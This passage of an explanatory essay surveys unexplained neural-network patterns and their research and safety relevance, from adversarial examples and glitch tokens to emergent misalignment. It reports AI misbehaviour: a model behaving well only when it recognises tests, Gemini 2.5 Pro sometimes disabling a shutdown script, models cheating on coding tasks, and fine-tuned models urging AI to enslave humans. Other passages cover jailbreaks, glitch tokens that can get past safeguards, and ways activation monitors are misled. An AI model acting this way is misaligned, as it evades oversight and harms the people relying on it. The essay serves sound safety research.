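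Another catalogue, Context Awesome's *awesome-deep-phenomena*, lists 592 resources in ten categories. It is a list of papers, so an observation can't appear there until someone has written a paper about it. Neural collapse, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis have their own categories, but outlier dimensions and attention sinks do not. Someone who has noticed a pattern could easily search such a list, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the pattern was new.

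### Two papers a month

Many papers on these patterns appear first on arXiv, a free repository where volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit only two new papers per calendar month. A limit of three active submissions at a time has also applied since 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of researchers who use AI tools. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026.

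Gault (2026) reported that arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. A report of a single unexplained plot could easily look like either. Submitting one is also risky, because rejected submissions count towards the monthly limit (Avasthi, 2026), and a one-plot note that the moderators reject uses up half of it.

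Avasthi mainly objects that the rule ties the pace of science to how much time volunteers have, just when AI tools let people get from a question to a result in days. The limit also favors large collaborations because, as telescoper (2026) notes, it applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. Five people who always write together could submit ten papers a month, compared with two for someone working alone.

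The limit probably does little to hinder careful work on unexplained patterns, because even with AI tools, few people will have two patterns a month that have survived all the necessary checks. Combining observations often improves them, too. For example, the growth of GPT-2's writing matrices and the behaviour of its LayerNorm scales belong in one paper, since each may explain gaps in the other. Revised versions do not count as new submissions, so researchers can add more models later. The limit is more likely to discourage reports of null results, because few people will use one of their two monthly submissions on a pattern that was not there. Null results could go in an appendix or a catalogue instead.

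Other recent arXiv rules may matter more. Since January 2026, newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas before an academic email address was enough. This affects independent researchers, who can afford to study small networks but may well not know anyone who could endorse them. In computer science, arXiv also now expects review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, so a survey is a slower way to publish a collection of small findings. The Decoder reported that this rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers.

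### Are such patterns worth explaining?

Even a well-reported pattern may not deserve years of other people's work. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that researchers have spent too much effort explaining, one at a time, famous phenomena that are surprising but hardly appear in practical applications. They call these phenomena edge cases and give three examples, which are grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis. In 2024, 389 main-track papers at three leading conferences mentioned at least one of the three.

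Some researchers start from the premise that such phenomena are rare in practice. In double descent, the test error falls as networks get larger, rises as they start to overfit, and then falls again. Suitable regularisation removes this effect, which generally does not appear when companies and researchers scale up language models. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could be trained alone to the same accuracy. But the original way to find the subnetwork was to train the large network first, so it saved no computation. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has since said that he doesn't think people should be working on it as a research area.

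The premise holds up well for these three, though recent work on pretraining raises some doubt about grokking. But Jeffares and van der Schaar chose them as representative edge cases, so we can't infer from them how many other phenomena are equally rare.

The next premise is that a narrow explanation, made to fit one phenomenon after the fact, teaches researchers little about anything else. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately absurd theory that prime numbers explain both double descent and grokking. Its mock mechanism is that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data favour prime-valued weights, and its mock application is regularising the number of primes.

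The prime count works because it rises with the size and number of the weights. Weights near 0 or 1 round to 0 or 1, which aren't prime. In the grokking example, the weights start small and grow later in training, around the time that test accuracy rises, so the number of primes rises too. In double descent, larger networks also have more weights. The theory would probably have failed on the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, because the weights there shrank sharply as the network grokked. Testing a theory on a second training recipe can therefore show that it is wrong even if it fits the first one perfectly.

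Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even the true reason, the size of the weights, might be too narrow to be useful. That is harder to accept, because Liu, Michaud and Tegmark built a serious theory of grokking on the size of the weights, and it made testable predictions about images and language, although later experiments counted against it. Jeffares and van der Schaar admit that the line between narrow and broad explanations is partly subjective.

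Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that phenomena are most valuable as tests of broad theories. Double descent challenged the standard view that test error should keep rising once a model becomes too complex, which led researchers to reconsider how to measure complexity. Prieto and colleagues developed a more numerically stable form of softmax through their work on grokking. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore recommend characterizing a phenomenon thoroughly, considering from the start how an explanation would be useful, and comparing rival theories directly.

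Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that much of the practical value in these examples came as a by-product. This also supports an objection to their argument, because by-products are hard to plan for. Prieto and colleagues, for example, found the rounding problem by asking in detail why small networks stop learning modular addition, which looks like a narrow question. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies already rely on such estimates. The reply is fair, but they give no evidence of how good the estimates are.

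Another objection is that people may study networks out of curiosity. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply by citing a survey of machine-learning papers in which 96 per cent mentioned performance as a value and more than half mentioned real-world application. These figures reflect what researchers say they value in print, so they don't show that understanding for its own sake has no value. Jeffares and van der Schaar say they don't want to discourage it, but they do want people to think more about practical impact.

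Outliers are a harder case for the argument. Kovaleva and colleagues described BERT's outlier dimensions in 2021, and a year later outliers were ruining the 8-bit compression of much larger models. Dismissing them as an edge case in 2021 would have been wrong, because whether a phenomenon is an edge case can change quickly. LLM.int8() was a narrow solution to the compression problem, but Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument excludes phenomena that are common in practice, and they accept that even a narrow solution to one of those may be valuable.

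### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about where regularities lead. They expect a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies. It would derive the behaviour of coarse quantities, such as the loss, from the basic equations of training, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They cite five kinds of evidence that this theory is emerging, namely simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, useful results about infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings, and universal behaviours.

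Universal behaviours, which many different systems share, are the most relevant to unexplained patterns. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures are quite different. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. Simon and colleagues argue that such shared behaviour should depend mainly on what the systems have in common, so it should be simpler to describe than any one of the systems. They add that Kepler, Boyle and Hooke all found laws before anyone could derive them.

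Behaviour shared across networks is a good reason to look for a common cause, but the cause may lie outside training. Heap and colleagues found readable features in random transformers, apparently because of regularities in the text, so tests of shared behaviour also need an untrained network as a control. Simon and colleagues accept that much of the universality may come from the data, and want a theory of data as well. They also mention recent evidence that the convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

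The historical comparison is weaker, because people remember the regularities that became laws and forget the rest. Simon and colleagues say that most coarse statistics of networks obey no simple law, or at least don't seem to. Their five kinds of evidence are also a selection of successes. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that supports the work, that the list began as advice for young researchers, and Kunin said that it covers the approaches they found most promising. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how often a newly noticed pattern leads to a theory.

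Their best practical example is a rule for how the learning rate and similar settings should change with a network's width. Theorists derived it by studying how training behaves as networks become infinitely wide. Engineers can now tune a small model and use the rule to carry the settings over to a large one, which takes much less compute than tuning the large one. Even here, the theory does not fully explain why the rule works so well at realistic widths.

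Both papers call for explanations that make predictions beyond the case they started from. Jeffares and van der Schaar want usefulness to influence a study from the beginning. Simon and colleagues also want a mature theory to be useful, but they advise against adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper, because this usually weakens the science and hardly affects practice. Simon and colleagues' advice seems better for the first report of a pattern, since any claim about its uses would be another guess.

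## Judging whether a pattern matters for understanding or safety

Explaining a single pattern can take years, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. A pattern matters for understanding if explaining it would change what people expect of other networks. It matters for safety if it helps people notice or prevent harmful behaviour, or if it shows that a method they rely on for this doesn't work. Nobody can be sure of either when a pattern is new, but four tests improve the guess.

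### Four tests of relevance

The easiest thing to check is whether the pattern occurs in models that people use. Attention sinks do, and OpenAI built a remedy for them into GPT-OSS. Grokking clearly occurs in small networks that see the same examples many times, but there is little evidence that it occurs in language-model pretraining.

Establishing that a pattern predicts behaviour is harder. The prediction should concern something a user would notice, and it should beat a simple baseline. The best single spectral measure barely passes this test, because it predicted robustness only slightly better than the number of parameters did.

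A pattern is even more valuable if people can use it to detect or prevent a failure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, December 2025) advises researchers to state the evidence for this without interpretability jargon. Suppose an SAE latent seems to represent the model's awareness that it is being tested. A plausible description of the latent is weak evidence, and researchers have much better evidence if adding a related vector to the activations makes the model blackmail people more often in a test.

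Finally, a pattern can show that an assumption behind a safety method is false. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The tests were designed on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it notices it is being tested.

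Alarming behaviour can fail these tests. In a Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers concluded from its written reasoning that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied.

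### Adversarial examples

The best-known oddity that later mattered is the adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used this name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label. For AlexNet, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.65 per cent of the range from black to white. People could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet classified one altered image after another as an ostrich.

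They also compared these changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks to classify digits, one with hidden layers of 100 units and one with hidden layers of 200. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20 per cent of the time, and those made for the smaller fooled the larger 7 per cent of the time. Random noise somewhat stronger than the adversarial changes fooled neither. Some examples even fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so they could not be an accident of one training run,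 but Szegedy and colleagues did not determine the cause.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions. For example, suppose a unit adds up 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.28. If every pixel with a weight of +1 goes up by 0.01 and every pixel with a weight of −1 goes down by 0.01, the sum rises by 7.84. The more pixels there are, the wider this gap becomes.

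This explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that are sensitive to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the sensitivity helps the network classify ordinary images. They write the label y as +1 or −1 and treat a feature as a function f of the image with an average of zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if this average stays positive after an opponent makes the worst permitted change to every image. If the average is 0.3 and the opponent can shift f by 0.5 in either direction, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature becomes misleading. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so the network learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

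"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that used images whose labels look wrong to a person. The researchers altered each picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class. They then gave it that class as its label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled a cat. A new network trained on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore contain real information about the classes.

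In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They started with a network made robust by training on adversarial examples. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer nearly matched those of the training image. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a new network that was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to adjust the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to adjust the images, so the images weren't just encoding that network's weights.

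The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights rather than features of the data. Cleaning the data would probably not remove these examples.

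Researchers found a use for adversarial examples long before they agreed on what causes them. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training data of a digit classifier and brought its test error below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for weight decay alone and about 1.3 per cent with dropout. Training on adversarial examples later became a standard way to make networks robust, but it has not solved the problem. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent.

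Similarly, a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can get a language model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that people can at present discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, and hopes that looking inside models will let developers block all of them systematically. The history of adversarial examples is a reason for caution, because image classifiers were still easy to fool even after a good explanation arrived within six years.

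Ilyas and colleagues also point out that when a method for explaining networks favours explanations that make sense to people, it hides the fragile features that the network uses.

### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some OpenAI models could not repeat certain strings that were single tokens in their vocabulary. The most famous became " SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat one of these strings, a model might produce an unrelated word or an evasive answer.

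The cause is that developers choose a language model's tokens before training it, by running a separate program, usually on a smaller collection of text. The program repeatedly joins common neighbouring pieces into longer ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains a token for the username TheNitromeFan and another for "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs without "Fan" after it. The model learns almost nothing about a token that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model.

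*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turns this explanation into a search method that mostly needs only the model's weights. Many models have two vectors for each token, one for reading it in the input and one for predicting it as output. Apart from weight decay, training changes an input vector only when its token occurs, so the input vectors of unseen tokens stay small or shrink towards zero. Output vectors change at every step, because the model learns not to predict the wrong tokens. Training therefore pushes the output vectors of tokens that are never the right answer in much the same direction. The method can look for small input vectors, or for output vectors that point the same way as those of tokens known to be unused.

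Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one, and counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. They could check the method on OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. When they ran the test on nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, the model failed to repeat 191 of 49,575 tokens, and 175 of these were among the 993 most suspicious. The vectors also tracked each token's frequency in the training text, over ten orders of magnitude. This is a much stronger result than finding the few tokens that people already knew about.

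Comparing models gives further support. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary comes from its own training text, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo, which uses the same vocabulary but different training text, had 178. The mismatch can't be the only factor, though, because Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary but had 3,161 and 800 confirmed tokens.

Developers can use the method to remove useless tokens, which take up space in the vocabulary, and to filter out inputs that would make a model misbehave. Land and Bartolo also warn that people could use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards. Their survey led to at least one repair, when Google's Gemma team fixed an error in how its software split certain web-page tags. The error was a fault in the vocabulary rather than a case of too little training.

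Glitch tokens are the most fully explained of the four cases, perhaps because the cause is so mundane. They persist because nothing in training corrects them, not because training favours them.

### Models that cannot keep repeating a word

When asked to repeat an ordinary word many times, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that this text sometimes contained passages ChatGPT had memorised from its training data, which made the failure a privacy problem.

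In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure in several open models to attention sinks. To turn the first token into a sink, a model must first recognise it. In LLaMA-2, the heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector stands out.

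A long run of one word produces nearly the same vector as the word on its own, because a weighted average of identical values equals any one of them. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the influence of any fixed text before it approaches zero, and the last copy becomes indistinguishable from a word that stands alone. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward block then give the copies massive activations, as they would a first token, and the copies become attention sinks too.

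To test this account, Yona and colleagues set the outputs of these neurons to zero. The abnormally large vectors shrank at both the first token and the repeated words. The researchers then designed a narrower repair, which does not intervene at the first token and keeps a responsible neuron at its ordinary level everywhere else. In their examples, a repaired model kept repeating the word as requested.

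They call the repair's effect on five benchmarks negligible. That seems fair for LLaMA-2, whose scores changed by −0.2 to +1.0 points. Mistral-7B did worse on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness. These losses are small, but a developer would want to know whether they are real before making the change permanent.

The explanation is also incomplete. Not every word triggers the failure, even in LLaMA-2, and the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to that model. Yona and colleagues say they do not know how a misplaced sink leads a model to reproduce its training data. They also could not inspect the model inside ChatGPT, so the original failure may have a different cause.

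This case is still the best argument for recording internal oddities before anyone needs them. Xiao and colleagues had studied sinks to process long texts, and Sun and colleagues had described massive activations mainly because they were strange. When other researchers needed to explain a leak of training data, most of the explanation had already been published in parts.

### Emergent misalignment

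In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time. They called this emergent misalignment. In a control, the user asked for the insecure code to teach a security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Both versions contained insecure code, so the code alone can't be the cause.

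Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect under more realistic conditions. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. This matters for the first test of relevance because developers do train models on tasks where cheating is sometimes rewarded, whereas they don't deliberately train them on insecure code.

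Work on the internal causes suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already contains. Researchers at OpenAI used SAEs to compare a model before and after this kind of fine-tuning and found several directions they describe as misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

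Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why a fine-tuned model misbehaves on some questions but not others. The model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations on the training prompts and on the unrelated evaluation questions in ways that overlapped moderately or strongly. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning moves the model in a few general directions instead of teaching it a separate rule about the training topic.

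They also varied the learning schedule in one of their fine-tuning set-ups to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example. Such a solution may still exist, but changing the schedule does not seem to be an easy way to reach it.

Knowing the directions involved in emergent misalignment has already suggested a way to prevent it. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang that removes the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. This can prevent the misalignment without changing the training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor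 find hidden behaviours.

However, Shone and Dunlap tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given a known fault. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is a fault to find and usually has many more changes to sort through.

### Eight patterns compared

The table covers these four cases and the four main phenomena. For each, it gives short answers to the five questions from the opening section, then lists the uses people have found.

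| Pattern | Is it real? | How far does it extend? | What does it do? | What produces it? | Why does training favour it? | Practical use | Safety use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth across layers | Yes | Many models, at different rates | Unclear | Longer outputs from later layers | Unclear | Designs that control the residual stream | None known |
| Heavy-tailed spectra | Yes, but the power law is disputed | Nearly all trained networks examined | Unclear | Data, noise or matrix structure | Disputed | Pruning, learning rates | None known |
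| Outliers and attention sinks | Yes | Most transformers | Supply constants, let heads switch off | Adam, softmax and pre-norm | Partly known | Compression, long texts | Repairing the repeated-word failure |
| Grokking | Yes | Mostly small networks | Replaces memorised answers with a rule | A general circuit that develops slowly | Partly known | More stable softmax | None yet |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Many classifiers, with transfer between them | Change the predicted class | Fragile features, and some blind spots | The features help on ordinary images | Better training | Testing and hardening models |
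| Glitch tokens | Yes | Every model family tested | Garble the output | A vocabulary that doesn't match the training text | It doesn't | Smaller vocabularies | Filtering inputs |
| Repeated-word failure | Yes | Several families, not every word | Derails the output, can expose training text | Copies mistaken for a first token | By-product of sinks | Little | Preventing leaks |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Several models, unevenly | Spreads misbehaviour to new topics | A shift in directions the model already has | Partly known | None known | Auditing, safer fine-tuning |

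All four main phenomena have led to engineering uses, but only outliers and sinks have led to a safety use, and that came indirectly, through a failure other people had noticed in a model's output. A likely reason for the difference is that engineering benefits are easier to measure. Someone who compresses a model can see how much memory it saves the same day, but it is hard to count the harmful outputs that a better understanding of spectra might have prevented.

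### Remembered cases are a biased sample

The four oddities at the bottom of the table all have a safety use because they were included for having mattered. Like Simon and colleagues' list of successes, the table does not show how often an oddity turns out to matter.

Szegedy and colleagues' paper introduced adversarial examples, but fewer people remember the other property it reported, which came first in the paper. Researchers at the time tried to interpret a unit by collecting the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found that these images had just as much in common. They concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to single units. This finding anticipated the later interest in directions in activation space. It may need qualifying, since Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons in language models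 are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

A fairer estimate would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcome. For example, researchers could take every paper from the 2019 ICML workshop on unusual behaviour in deep networks and check whether each pattern held up, was explained and was put to use. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a use, or nearly every pattern would qualify.

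The table is also biased towards patterns that drew attention because a model did something visibly wrong. Adversarial examples, repeated-word failures and emergent misalignment all began this way, and glitch tokens became famous for the same reason. By contrast, three of the four main phenomena began as statistics of weights or activations, and grokking began as a curve of test accuracy. The record therefore supports taking odd behaviour seriously much more than taking odd statistics seriously, and the history of adversarial examples is only weak evidence that a new pattern in GPT-2's weights matters.

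### Patterns that mislead monitoring tools

A pattern that isn't useful in itself can still matter if it interferes with a safety tool. Suppose a monitor summarises a text by averaging the model's activations over 100 tokens. At one coordinate, the first token has a massive activation of 2,600 and the other 99 have values of about 0.2. The average is about 26, nearly all of it from the first token, whose vector is the same in every text. If the monitor measures the similarity between two texts, this coordinate can make a harmless text and a dangerous one look almost identical. A monitor that looks for unusually long vectors would raise an alarm at the start of every text.

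Researchers who know about massive activations can avoid the problems they cause by leaving out the first token or rescaling the coordinates. Patterns that nobody has recorded, or that appear only in some models, are more dangerous. For example, a monitor developed on a model with one kind of normalisation may not work on a model with another kind.

Judging whether a pattern matters has become more pressing because developers increasingly want to monitor activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that researchers worry about relying on a model's written reasoning because more of the model's work now happens without appearing there. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring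 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools that look inside a model don't automatically show whether a pattern matters. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. The paper also describes how different groups of neuroscientists analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. For an important audit, it would be sensible to have a second team analyse the same activations without seeing the first team's conclusions.

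### Catalogues or safety problems first

One way to start is to record whatever looks odd and hope that some of it turns out to be useful. Anthropic's interpretability team does some of this in its running notes, *Circuits Updates* (2026), which include minor results the team is unlikely ever to write a paper about. The team asks readers to treat these results like remarks at a lab meeting. Publishing such notes takes little effort, and an observation can become useful to somebody working on a quite different problem, as happened with the repeated-word failure.

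The stronger version of this view is that important discoveries can't be planned. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader asks people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. A third agrees that curiosity drives discovery but points out that it also drove the development of AI, and so helped create the risks that safety researchers now face.

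Newton and Darwin are also remembered cases, so the comparison is as selective as the list of famous oddities.

The alternative is to start from a safety problem and study a pattern only if it helps. The Google DeepMind team adopted this approach after giving up on reverse-engineering networks completely. The team asks researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a "proxy task" that measures progress toward it on today's models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging progress mainly by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. The team says in hindsight that this taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from direct tests, such as whether classifiers built on SAEs would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

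The team recommends settings that resemble future systems in important ways. It explicitly leaves out toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because it is too easy to study quirks that do not generalise, though it would still consider such projects given a more convincing reason for them. The main phenomena partly support this caution. Zeroing massive activations destroyed LLaMA-2's performance, but GPT-2 kept working, and the growth seen in GPT-2's writing matrices is much weaker even in larger versions of GPT-2. On the other hand, outlier dimensions were first seen as a quirk of BERT, a model about as small as GPT-2 Small.

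Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that it used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding the root causes of incidents. The team still makes room for basic science on how models think and generalise.

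Critics worry that improving the measurements will become the goal. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, because those who mix the two do neither well. Google DeepMind recognises part of this risk, warning that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly admit to lying. But its definition of a proxy task is broad enough to weaken the objection. When the aim is to understand a phenomenon, the task can be a falsifiable prediction, which any good explanation should offer anyway.

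The Google DeepMind team also suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the findings are real. Researchers who find no such task may extend the period once. This limit would have cut off some good work, including a project supervised by Lindsey that went a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to the model's usual assistant character. The Google DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's team can ignore the limit because it has early access to new models and an unusually good sense of what to pursue, both of which most people lack.

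For most unexplained patterns, a short exploration and a published note are more worthwhile than years of work on an explanation. Someone who finds that activations grow steadily across a model's layers could spend two weeks testing whether this helps with monitoring, for instance whether a classifier trained on one layer's activations works on the next layer after rescaling. If it does, others can test this use on current models. If it doesn't, the plots and the failed test can go into a catalogue, which may keep others from repeating the work.
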